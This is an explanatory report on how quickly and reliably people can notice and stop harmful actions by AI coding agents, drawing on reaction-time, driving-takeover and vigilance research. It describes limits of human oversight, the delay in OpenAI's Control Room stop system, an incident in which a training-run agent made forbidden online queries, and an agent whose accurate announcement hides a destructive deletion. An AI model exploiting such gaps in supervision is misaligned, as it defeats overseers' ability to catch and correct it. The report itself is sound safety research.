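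A rule like this can save a lot of time. If it removed nine-tenths of the output, the supervisor would have 240 words to read per prompt. Reading them takes a minute, and the agent needs nearly two minutes per prompt, so the supervisor could easily keep up. But if the rule also removed one harmful action in five, even a perfect reader would miss those actions. Someone who chooses what to skip while skimming is also applying a rule, and nobody has checked how many harmful actions that rule misses.

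Readers can also go faster if they know what is coming. Soltan and colleagues showed students a patient's diagnosis before a sentence about the symptoms. When the students read carefully, this cut the time they spent looking at the sentence by about 14%, from 4.2 seconds to 3.6. An agent that announces what it is about to do might help its supervisor in the same way. In the experiment, however, the diagnosis fitted the symptoms. The agent in the ledger example accurately announced that it was "removing files older than 30 days", but this would have made the deletion look like just what the user had asked for.

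## How quickly can a person respond once a problem appears?

A person can press a button about a fifth of a second after a shape appears on a screen. Drivers need around a second and a half to brake for something unexpected, and often several seconds to take over from an automated car. Someone supervising an AI agent usually has to read and understand a command before deciding to stop it, which probably takes at least as long as a takeover. The agent may also keep running for a while after the person presses stop.

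### The fastest response

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to make one fixed response to one expected event. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured it in 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65. A black-and-white bull's-eye appeared on the left or right of a screen, and participants pressed a mouse button as fast as they could. The average time was 231 milliseconds (ms). That included 17.8 ms of delay from the monitor and mouse, so the people themselves took about 213 ms.

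Reactions slowed by 0.55 ms per year of age, so a 65-year-old would be only about 22 ms slower than a 25-year-old. Older participants seem to have noticed the bull's-eye as quickly as younger ones but pressed the button more slowly. Woods and colleagues also timed how long each person took to tap a finger. Subtracting this from the reaction time left about 131 ms for detecting the bull's-eye, regardless of age.

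Other large studies have reported average reaction times from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms. Slow equipment may explain part of the difference, because screens, mice and software can add as much as 100 ms to a measurement. When Woods and colleagues repeated their test on the same equipment with 189 Californians, the average was 238 ms.

The test conditions were very easy. The target was large and bright, a new one appeared every 1 to 1.8 seconds, participants already had a finger on the button, and the whole test took four minutes. Even so, participants slowed by 9 ms between the first 20 trials and the last 20, and failed to give a valid response to about 3% of the targets. Someone supervising an agent may wait 40 minutes for a harmful action without knowing what it will look like. A fifth of a second is therefore the minimum response time, and a supervisor will usually take much longer.

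### Choosing between responses

A supervisor has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones and choose how to respond. Psychologists study a simpler version of this with choice reaction tasks, in which people give a different response to each of several possible events.

In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed the separate steps of a response by comparing tasks that differ by only one step. Suppose a person does three tasks. In the first, they press a button whenever any light comes on. In the second, they press it only for a red light. In the third, they press a left button for red and a right button for green. Subtracting the first task's time from the second's gives the time needed to tell the colours apart, and subtracting the second's from the third's gives the time needed to choose a button. The method assumes that adding a step doesn't change how long the others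 take, which may not be true.

*Vibrotactile display design*, a study of how fast people react to vibrations on the skin, divides a reaction into detecting the event, discriminating it from others, selecting a response and moving. It cites experiments in which discrimination and selection affected reaction time more than detection and movement did. Discrimination is also the hard part of supervising an agent.

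Reaction time grows with the number of alternatives, but more and more slowly. The psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman described the relationship in the early 1950s, and researchers now call it the Hick–Hyman law, or just Hick's law:

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

RT is the reaction time and *n* is the number of equally likely alternatives. The constant *a* is the part of the reaction time that doesn't depend on *n*, and *b* is the time added whenever *n* + 1 doubles. A typical value for *b* is about 150 ms. With that value, setting *a* to 63 ms makes the formula match the 213 ms that Woods and colleagues measured for a single response.

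| Alternatives (n) | log₂(n + 1) | Predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63 + 150 = 213 ms |
| 3 | 2 | 63 + 300 = 363 ms |
| 7 | 3 | 63 + 450 = 513 ms |

Hick added one to *n* because he counted "no stimulus" as another possibility, according to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*. Many later researchers use log₂(*n*) instead, along with a constant for the time a person needs to see and move however many choices there are. Hick worked partly from data J. Merkel collected in 1885. Merkel's participants rested their fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched the numeral they saw, with Arabic numerals for the right hand and Roman numerals for the left.

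The law has several exceptions. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites earlier research reporting that people who have practised a task enough can respond equally fast however many choices there are. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*, cite findings that the eyes start moving towards a target just as quickly when it could appear in several places. But a more recent study, *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, found that people took about 37 ms longer when they had to choose which of two visible targets to look at than when there was only one. In *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes found that people responded fastest when there was only one possible target, but that going from two targets to four or eight slowed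 them only slightly.

Part of the effect of adding alternatives may also come from the design of the experiments, because with fewer alternatives, each one comes up more often and people have seen it more recently. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) kept frequency and recency constant for some of the stimuli, and the effect for those stimuli shrank by about two-thirds.

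Psychologists still disagree about why the law holds. Hick thought of the brain as a communication channel that can carry only so much information per second. As *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* recounts, the psychologist Donald Laming objected that the underlying theory depends on coding many messages together, while people in these experiments respond to one stimulus at a time.

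The law suggests that extra buttons slow a supervisor very little. In the worked example, going from one button to seven adds 0.3 seconds, so a screen could offer "pause", "undo" and "ask why" beside "stop". But the law applies to people who already know which button goes with which event. Nobody has told the supervisor in the ledger example to press "stop" on seeing `find`, and stopping would be the wrong response to most `find` commands.

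### Doing two things at once, and changing one's mind

Most people who supervise a coding agent are also doing something else, such as answering messages or watching a second agent. If two events that each need a response arrive close together, people respond to the second more slowly than usual. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

The usual explanation, which Harold Pashler set out in a 1994 review, *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, is that people can perceive one event while responding to another but can only select one response at a time. For example, two tasks might each take 350 ms, with 100 ms to perceive the event, 150 ms to select a response and 100 ms to move. If the second event comes 50 ms after the first, the person has perceived it 150 ms after the first event but doesn't finish selecting the first response until 250 ms. Selecting the second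 response is delayed by those 100 ms, so the second reaction time rises from 350 ms to 450 ms.

Some researchers think people share their attention between the two decisions instead of strictly taking turns, and long practice can shorten the delay. Still, a supervisor's decisions take far longer than 150 ms. If judging one agent's command takes five seconds of thought, another agent's command could wait for most of that time.

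People also sometimes start a response and then realise they shouldn't make it. Someone clicking through approval prompts may already be pressing "allow" when they notice the word "ledger". The stop-signal task measures how late a person can still cancel a response. Participants respond quickly to a shape, for example by pressing a key, but on about a quarter of trials a tone signals that they should not respond.

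Researchers can't time a cancelled response directly, so they infer how long cancelling takes. *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (Logan and Cowan, 1984) models the task as a race between going and stopping, and whichever process finishes first determines what the person does. If someone normally responds to a shape in 500 ms, and manages to cancel half the time when a stop tone comes 280 ms after the shape, then stopping takes about 220 ms. This is called the stop-signal reaction time, and it is usually between 200 and 250 ms in healthy young adults.

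A person who notices a problem in the last fifth of a second before clicking will therefore probably click anyway. Users can take as long as they like before responding to an approval prompt, but they have very little time to stop once they have begun to click. The laboratory figure may be optimistic, because participants expect to cancel often and tend to slow down in case they have to. People approving routine actions are unlikely to do the same.

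### Braking for something unexpected

Braking for a hazard is a simple emergency response that drivers have practiced often. Marc Green's *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) reviewed studies of how long drivers take to notice a hazard and move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. The time depended mostly on what the drivers expected.

| What the driver responds to | Typical time until braking |
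|---|---|
| A signal the driver knows is coming | 0.70–0.75 seconds |
| An unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front | about 1.25 seconds |
| A surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into the car's path | about 1.5 seconds |

Even the fully prepared driver takes more than three times as long to respond as the people pressing a mouse button, partly because a foot has further to travel than a finger. The surprised driver takes twice as long as the prepared one to press the same pedal, and spends the extra time working out what is happening and what to do about it.

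Many driving experiments measure the reactions of prepared drivers, because people who know they are in an experiment tend to expect something to happen. A laboratory test of agent supervision would have the same problem. Participants told to look for harmful actions will respond faster than an office worker who has used the same agent for months without trouble.

A person supervising an agent is more like someone in a self-driving car than like Green's drivers, who were all already driving, watching the road and aware of the traffic around them.

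### Taking over from an automated car

In research on automated driving, takeover time runs from when the car asks the driver to take control until the driver first intervenes, for example by steering, braking or switching the automation off. Most experiments use simulators. The car drives itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road or does something else, and then an alert sounds.

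*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 2017) reports how long people took to resume control of a simulated car when there was no emergency. The 26 participants rode at 70 miles per hour and took back control at their own pace when prompted. They watched the road in one condition and read a magazine in another. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from 2 to nearly 26 seconds when watching, and from about 3 to 21 seconds when reading.

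The range of takeover times matters more than the median when designing a warning. Half of the readers' takeovers took longer than six seconds, so a car that gave up control six seconds after its alert would often have nobody driving it.

People respond faster when a situation is urgent. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019), combined 129 studies, most of which involved more urgent situations than Eriksson and Stanton's. Takeover time averaged about 2.7 seconds across the studies' conditions, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and if the alert included a sound or vibration rather than only a light.

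Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Conditions that slow the typical driver slow some drivers much more, and crashes often involve the slowest drivers.

A newer meta-analysis, Starla Weaver and Patricia DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), combined 51 experiments to examine how well drivers took over as well as how fast. Drivers took over less well when they were doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking and using the hands. There was weak evidence that they did worse with less warning. Giving them extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference in the forms researchers had tried.

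The finding about shared abilities suggests that office work interferes with supervising an agent. Reading an email requires vision and language comprehension, as does reading an action stream. Listening to music would probably interfere much less.

### Acting before understanding

A driver can grab the wheel within two or three seconds of an alert because the required action is clear and the wheel is always in the same place. The driver can do this without knowing why the car needs them to take over. Working that out takes longer, and drivers often make their first response before they have done so.

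Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, measured how long people take to understand a traffic situation, separately from how long they take to respond. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a map of the road and estimated each car's speed relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

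A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds is therefore probably steering with an incomplete picture of the traffic. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning and found that those with less time acted sooner but handled the situation less well. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of the car. Takeover time, as most studies measure it, covers only the start of this process.

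Acting before understanding the problem makes sense if the first action is safe. Drivers who hold the wheel or ease off the accelerator usually do no harm, and it gives them time to look around. Pausing an agent can serve the same purpose, because a paused agent mostly does nothing. A supervisor who finds a command odd could pause the agent first and read the file listing afterwards, which might cut the response time from ten seconds to two. But this only works for people who are willing to pause on a vague suspicion and be wrong most of the time.

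### How far does driving resemble supervising an agent?

Supervising an agent is in some ways easier than supervising a self-driving car. A driver who takes over must immediately steer a moving car, while a supervisor can stop an agent with a single key and doesn't have to continue its work by hand. The supervisor can then safely think for ten minutes. The physical response also takes little time, since the supervisor's hands are often already on the keyboard.

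Recognising the problem is much harder. Almost every takeover experiment starts with an alert, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were slower without a sound or vibration. In the ledger example, no alarm would have sounded, because nothing in the action stream counted as an error. The clock started when the command appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone was looking. (People often fail to notice such events at all, but the times here are for someone who does notice.)

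Drivers can also recognize a traffic hazard by sight, whereas someone supervising an agent has to read and understand text. Reading the `find` command takes nearly two seconds. A well-informed supervisor who was already paying attention might need another three to eight seconds to connect it with the file listing and decide to interrupt. The total of five to ten seconds is only a guess, because nobody seems to have measured this with real action streams, but it is similar to the takeover times of people who had been reading a magazine.

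A less informed supervisor could take much longer, even with practice using the stop button. The contractor who started on Monday might spend minutes opening one of the files or asking a colleague before reaching the conclusion that the bookkeeper reached in seconds.

The driving figures are probably a lower limit on response time for a supervisor who has to understand an action before stopping it. A supervisor who pauses the agent at the first sign of trouble could respond as quickly as the drivers.

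### How long the machine takes to stop

After a person decides to stop a model, there is a further delay before it stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and can stop jobs on the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI presents the system as one part of a wider set of safeguards, which it laid out in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

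A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The check uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers, which can be out of date, so a job may keep its old permission for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants stops to be immediate.

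Thirty-five seconds is the maximum for research jobs, including model training and testing. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public products run on a more centralised system with its own shutdown mechanism. A person using a coding agent on their own computer should wait much less, because the harness runs on the same machine and can stop sending requests immediately.

In either case, stopping the model may not stop a command the agent has already started. Control Room refuses the job's next request for output, but that alone doesn't interrupt a deletion that is under way. A harness can end a running command if its developers have built it to do so, but it usually can't recall an email or a payment.

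The longest delays tend to come from organisations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times for an incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful forbidden query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, about 50 times as long as it took to acknowledge the alert.

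### How many actions finish before the agent stops

The number of actions that an agent completes before it stops is roughly

actions = (human delay + machine delay) ÷ average time between actions

A coding agent at ordinary speed probably acts once every 5 to 15 seconds on average. The table shows the formula's results for both ends of that range, and for twenty agents that together take two actions a second. The delay starts when the harmful action appears on the screen, and the counts exclude that action. A count of 0.3 means roughly a three-in-ten chance of one more action.

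| Human response and machine delay | Total delay | One agent, an action every 15 s | One agent, an action every 5 s | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction, immediate stop | 0.2 s | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Surprised driver's braking time, immediate stop | 1.5 s | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Magazine reader's takeover time, immediate stop | 6 s | 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Magazine reader's takeover time, 35-second stop | 41 s | 2.7 | 8.2 | 82 |
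| Reading 240 words first, immediate stop | 60 s | 4 | 12 | 120 |
| Reading 240 words first, 35-second stop | 95 s | 6.3 | 19 | 190 |

The 240 words are the average output per action in Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. The last column assumes that a single command stops all twenty agents. If only one agent has gone wrong, most of the actions in that column will be harmless.

A supervisor who takes six seconds to stop a single agent with a quick stop key will usually do so within about one further action, which is better than the gap between reading and writing speeds might suggest. This speed is useful when harm builds up over many steps, such as when an agent sends wrong invoices to one customer after another. If an invoice goes out every 10 seconds, a six-second response would let through one or two, compared with about ten for a response of a minute and a half.

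A stop key doesn't help much when a single action does all the damage. Suppose the `find` command deletes the 95 ledgers at a steady rate over two seconds, and the stop key ends it instantly. A supervisor who pressed the key 213 ms after the command started would lose about ten ledgers. One who took as long as a surprised driver would lose 71, and one who read the command to the end at normal speed would lose nearly all of them.

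The counts would be higher during a burst. At three actions a second, an agent would take 18 actions in the six seconds a distracted person needs to respond. Counting actions can also understate the damage, because one action may run a script that sends a thousand emails.

The figures for the September incident are far above the range in the table. If an agent had taken one action every 10 seconds, it would have completed 72 before the alert, another 18 before anyone acknowledged it, and about 900 between the alert and the end of the run. If stopping the agent had taken 35 seconds, and somebody had given the order as soon as they acknowledged the alert, those 900 actions would have been reduced to a few dozen.

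Stock markets ran into the same limit when computers took over much of the trading. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched price records from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 crashes and spikes that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 ms to realise that the king is in trouble. A trader watching one of these crashes could have stopped their own program from trading in the next one, but the price had usually finished falling before they understood what was happening.

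## How does attention decline over a long watch?

People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on, with most of the decline in the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and still disagree about its cause. Watchers may become less able to recognise signals, less willing to report them, or more prone to brief lapses of attention. Recent evidence points mainly to the last two, though people do seem to get worse at recognising signals in some fast and difficult tasks.

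### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter about tank crews published by the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his best-known experiment in 1948.

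In the Mackworth clock test, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report this. Shalev gives 12 of these signals in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both could be right if each half hour included ten minutes without signals. At 12 per half hour, a two-hour watch would contain 48 signals in about 7,200 steps, or one in 150.

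Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A drop of that size can mean a large increase in misses. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, shows results from three laboratories whose tests had about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%, so misses rose from about 15% to 25%. In the other two, detections fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

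Mackworth also had some participants watch for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between, and they recovered completely after the break. Another group watched for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but their performance improved sharply when the message arrived.

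Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to the decline. Feedback on how well people were doing did reduce or remove it, according to *The vigilance decrement*.

Urging people to try harder failed, but a telephone message with the same content worked. The review treats the call as an interruption, similar to a break. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

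### How soon the decline begins

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. When the signal stayed in one place, such as a spot of light, performance declined only slightly, and nearly all of the decline came within about 35 minutes. The decline was larger when the signal moved, as Mackworth's pointer did. Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes, but that explanation fits poorly with the sudden improvement after the telephone call.

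*Vigilance and Target Detection* gives a similar range of 20 to 35 minutes for the whole decline, with at least half of it in the first 15. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern across the field, with a steep early fall followed by a plateau or a slower decline.

The steep part of the decline may start earlier than the older studies suggest. Teichner complained that researchers often averaged detections over 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the period of fastest change. Some used signals so rare that a shorter period would have contained hardly any. Few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so it was hard to tell how much their detection had declined. Teichner concluded that no available study really met his standards, and he had to relax them to have anything to analyse.

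In some newer tasks, the decline takes only minutes. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe one in which people watch a continuous stream of images and have to respond to the ones that last longer. Nine in ten images last 800 milliseconds, and the rest last 1,120. People's detection rate drops within three minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether a decline over minutes and a decline over an hour are the same phenomenon.

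The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns end before even a fast decline in attention could begin. The longest turns last over 45 minutes, which is long enough for nearly all of the decline to occur. A user who supervises many short turns in a row may also be watching for an hour in total, although typing each new prompt might refresh their attention, as the telephone call did.

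People can also become slower to respond to the signals they notice. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, participants watched a clock like Mackworth's for double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As time passed, they missed more double steps and took longer to respond to the light. Both effects were much smaller in a group that was interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. Participants were also best at detecting double steps when they were responding quickly to the light. Someone supervising an agent may therefore take longer to stop a bad action late in a watch, when they are also more likely to miss it.

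### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Signal detection theory calculates an observer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) from the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −2 for 2%.

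Signal detection theory assumes that each event gives the observer some evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the averages is d′. The observer reports an event when the evidence passes a cutoff, and c is the distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means the observer leans towards not reporting events.

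Suppose a supervisor stops 85% of harmful actions at the start of a watch and 70% at the end, while the share of harmless actions they stop falls from 5% to 2%.

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| z(H) | 1.036 | 0.524 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| d′ | 2.68 | 2.58 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The supervisor's sensitivity to suspicious commands (d′) has hardly changed, but their criterion is much stricter, so they need stronger evidence before they interrupt one. Even if d′ had stayed at 2.68, the stricter criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate to about 72%.

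Psychologists began applying these formulas to long watches in 1963 and soon disagreed about whether sensitivity falls. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter but their sensitivity did not fall. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch a clock hand that occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity fell. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence in 1977. He concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter over time and that this often explained the whole decline. When sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by around 20%.

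A later meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues (1995) suggested that losses of sensitivity are much more common. It combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, the researchers subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the variation in the data. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity declined in the vast majority of conditions. See and colleagues concluded that, in a wide range of tasks, people become worse at telling signals from harmless events.

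### What makes the decline larger

A high event rate is one of the main causes of a larger decline. When people have more events to check per minute, they detect signals less accurately and more slowly, and their performance usually drops more over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that this holds even when the same share of events are signals, so rarer signals aren't the only cause.

People can also get worse at detecting signals when they have to compare frequent events with something in memory. In a 1979 experiment, Raja Parasuraman had people listen to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them. Others heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. All the groups became less willing to report a signal over time, but only the group that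 had to remember the usual tone and heard 30 sounds a minute became less able to tell signals from other sounds.

Memory may not be the whole explanation. *The vigilance decrement* suggests that people may get used to a repeated tone and so respond less to a nearly identical one. The hidden tone is quite different from the noise around it, so this might not happen with it.

Faint signals are harder to detect than strong ones from the start of a watch, and sensitivity to them also falls further. In one experiment, turning up the volume halfway through a listening task improved detection for the rest of the session. For someone supervising an agent, a faint signal might be a harmful command that looks almost the same as a routine one. The `find` command in the ledger example was faint in this sense, even though it was legible.

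See and colleagues found that the effect of event rate depends on the type of task. They separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive ones, in which people judge letters, numbers or other symbols. When people had to compare a sensory signal with one they remembered, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to an effect size of about 1 at the fastest, around 60 events a minute. For cognitive tasks that relied on memory, the predicted loss was slightly smaller at faster event rates.

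Unpredictable timing also makes people worse at detecting signals. If events come at regular intervals, a watcher can relax briefly between them. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, people had to watch continuously, and they performed worse.

The evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In 1963, Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal onwards. But J. A. Adams and colleagues ran experiments with 6 to 36 sources, each of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours. Their participants missed a fair number of signals throughout, so a steady detection rate can mean that people were never very good at the task.

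Practice may prevent the decline if it makes the task automatic. In an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider, people did several hundred practice trials. Their performance then stayed steady on tasks they could do with little effort and declined only on those that still required deliberate thought. A programmer might learn to recognise a familiar dangerous command automatically, but working out that a folder of "old exports" contains the company's only ledgers will probably always take some thought.

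### Does watching use up mental resources?

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews (2008) argue that watching for rare signals is hard mental work that gradually uses up the resources people need to process information. Their theory predicts that watchers lose sensitivity, meaning they become less able to tell signals from harmless events, especially when events are frequent and difficult to judge. Parasuraman's results with tones roughly match this prediction.

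People find these tasks demanding. Participants in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, rated a 12-minute watch at an average of 80 out of 100 for mental effort and 53 for stress. But the study's main results are difficult to explain by depleted mental resources.

The researchers told participants to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers watching a network. Every 1.5 seconds, the screen showed four three-digit numbers, each representing activity on one server. The numbers came from a bell curve centred on 490 on normal trials and 510 on malicious ones. Both curves had a standard deviation of 20, so a single number was weak evidence and participants had to estimate the average of all four. They pressed the space bar if they thought the activity was malicious. One in five trials was malicious. The analysis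 covered 180 people.

Hit and false alarm rates each fell by only about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four. Gyles and colleagues used a model to look for changes that these rates might not show. In the model, a person on each trial either paid attention and compared their estimate of the average with a cutoff, or lapsed and guessed.

| | First four minutes | Last four minutes |
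|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the average (standard deviation) | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Cutoff, relative to 500 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Share of trials with a lapse | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse | 70% | 56% |

Participants became slightly more accurate when they were paying attention. The average of four numbers has a standard deviation of 10, and adding the participants' own error to that gives a d′ of about 1.51 at the start and 1.56 at the end. They may have learned to take in more of the numbers, or improved with practice. If their resources were running out, they should have become less accurate.

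The watch lasted only 12 minutes, and a longer one might have tired them more, but other experiments, including earlier work by the same researchers, have found declines within that time. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because one message seems unlikely to restore resources that an hour of watching had used up. In 1984, Warm and colleagues themselves found that detections fell over time when people checked pairs of digits against a simple rule but rose when the rule was more complicated. Under the theory, the harder task should have used up resources faster, although later researchers didn't always reproduce the improvement.

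### Does attention wander?

Other psychologists think attention declines because there is too little to do. A watch is repetitive and almost nothing happens, so people start thinking about something else. In Thomson, Besner and Smilek's (2015) version of this idea, a person's mental capacity stays constant, but they gradually lose control over where it goes, or choose to use it for other thoughts. They can still do the task, which would explain why an interruption restores performance so quickly.

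Lapses of this kind can look like a change in both sensitivity and criterion, even when a supervisor judges the actions they look at just as they did before. If the supervisor who stops 85% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones stops paying attention for a fifth of the watch, and stops no actions during that time, their hit rate falls to 68% and their false-alarm rate to 4%. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.68 to 2.22, and c rises from 0.30 to 0.64.

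Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) separated lapses of attention from changes in bias and sensitivity by varying how obvious the signals were. A person who misses an unmistakable signal probably wasn't paying attention. They found more lapses over time, along with a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and lower sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same method found consistent evidence only for lapses and changes in bias. In one of them, researchers reanalysed a large experiment that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity and found lapses instead.

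Gyles and colleagues also found that lapses increased, but the rise from 5% to 7% was too small to noticeably affect detections in that experiment. The average lapse rate of about 6% is close to how often people in an earlier study said they were thinking about something else.

The high effort ratings may not count against the idea that people have too little to do, since much of the effort could go into staying focused on something dull. Ratings taken at the end of a watch can't separate that effort from the effort of judging the numbers.

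### Do people just become more reluctant to report?

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argue that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments is due to people adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Their argument depends on people making few false alarms in these tasks, which Skinner and Giesbrecht also consider a serious problem.

Suppose a supervisor sees 500 harmless actions in each of two hours and wrongly stops none of them. A false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z value, so researchers replace it with a small value such as 0.1%. If hits fall from 85% to 70%, the calculated d′ then falls from 4.13 to 3.61, even if the supervisor is just as sensitive and has only become more reluctant to stop actions. In that case, a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have fallen to about 0.02%, but 500 actions an hour are far too few to show the difference.

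To get around this, Thomson and colleagues ran an experiment that produced more false alarms. Participants read words one at a time and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, while for the other group, some named creatures without four legs, which people could more easily mistake for a target. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers included every word in the calculation. But when they compared the targets with only these similar words, people had become stricter about which words they responded to, and no less sensitive.

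Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the research, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees. Many older experiments did produce enough false alarms, and some of them still found a loss of sensitivity, particularly at high event rates. The review argues that rejecting sensitivity losses altogether is unjustified, but accepts that some reported losses came from how researchers measured them. It recommends repeating the work of See and colleagues with methods that avoid this measurement problem.

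Skinner and Giesbrecht think the image task would be a good place to start, because it produces a decline so quickly that researchers could repeat it several times in a session. So far, studies using it have reported only detection rates, because people make too few false alarms in that task too, so its three-minute decline could come from either cause. Researchers could encourage more false alarms by changing the rewards, the instructions or the share of signals. Jerison objected to this kind of change decades ago, arguing that people on a real watch rarely raise false alarms and that a task that makes them do so may no longer test the same thing.

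If people do become stricter, the most likely reason is that they learn how rare the signals are. Experimenters often give participants a practice session with many signals, so they start the real test expecting too many. In 1978, Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that people begin by reporting signals too often, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true number. Rarity also causes misses even without a long watch. A new user who has just read about an agent deleting somebody's files may make the same adjustment over their first few weeks.

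The network experiment is an exception, because the cutoff barely moved even though half the practice trials were malicious and only a fifth of the real ones were. Gyles and colleagues suggest this was because they had told participants that normal activity usually stayed below 500 and malicious activity above it, and because a number is easy to remember exactly. Most people supervising an agent have no such number, but a written rule, such as "stop anything that deletes files outside the `tmp` folder", might keep their criterion steady in a similar way.

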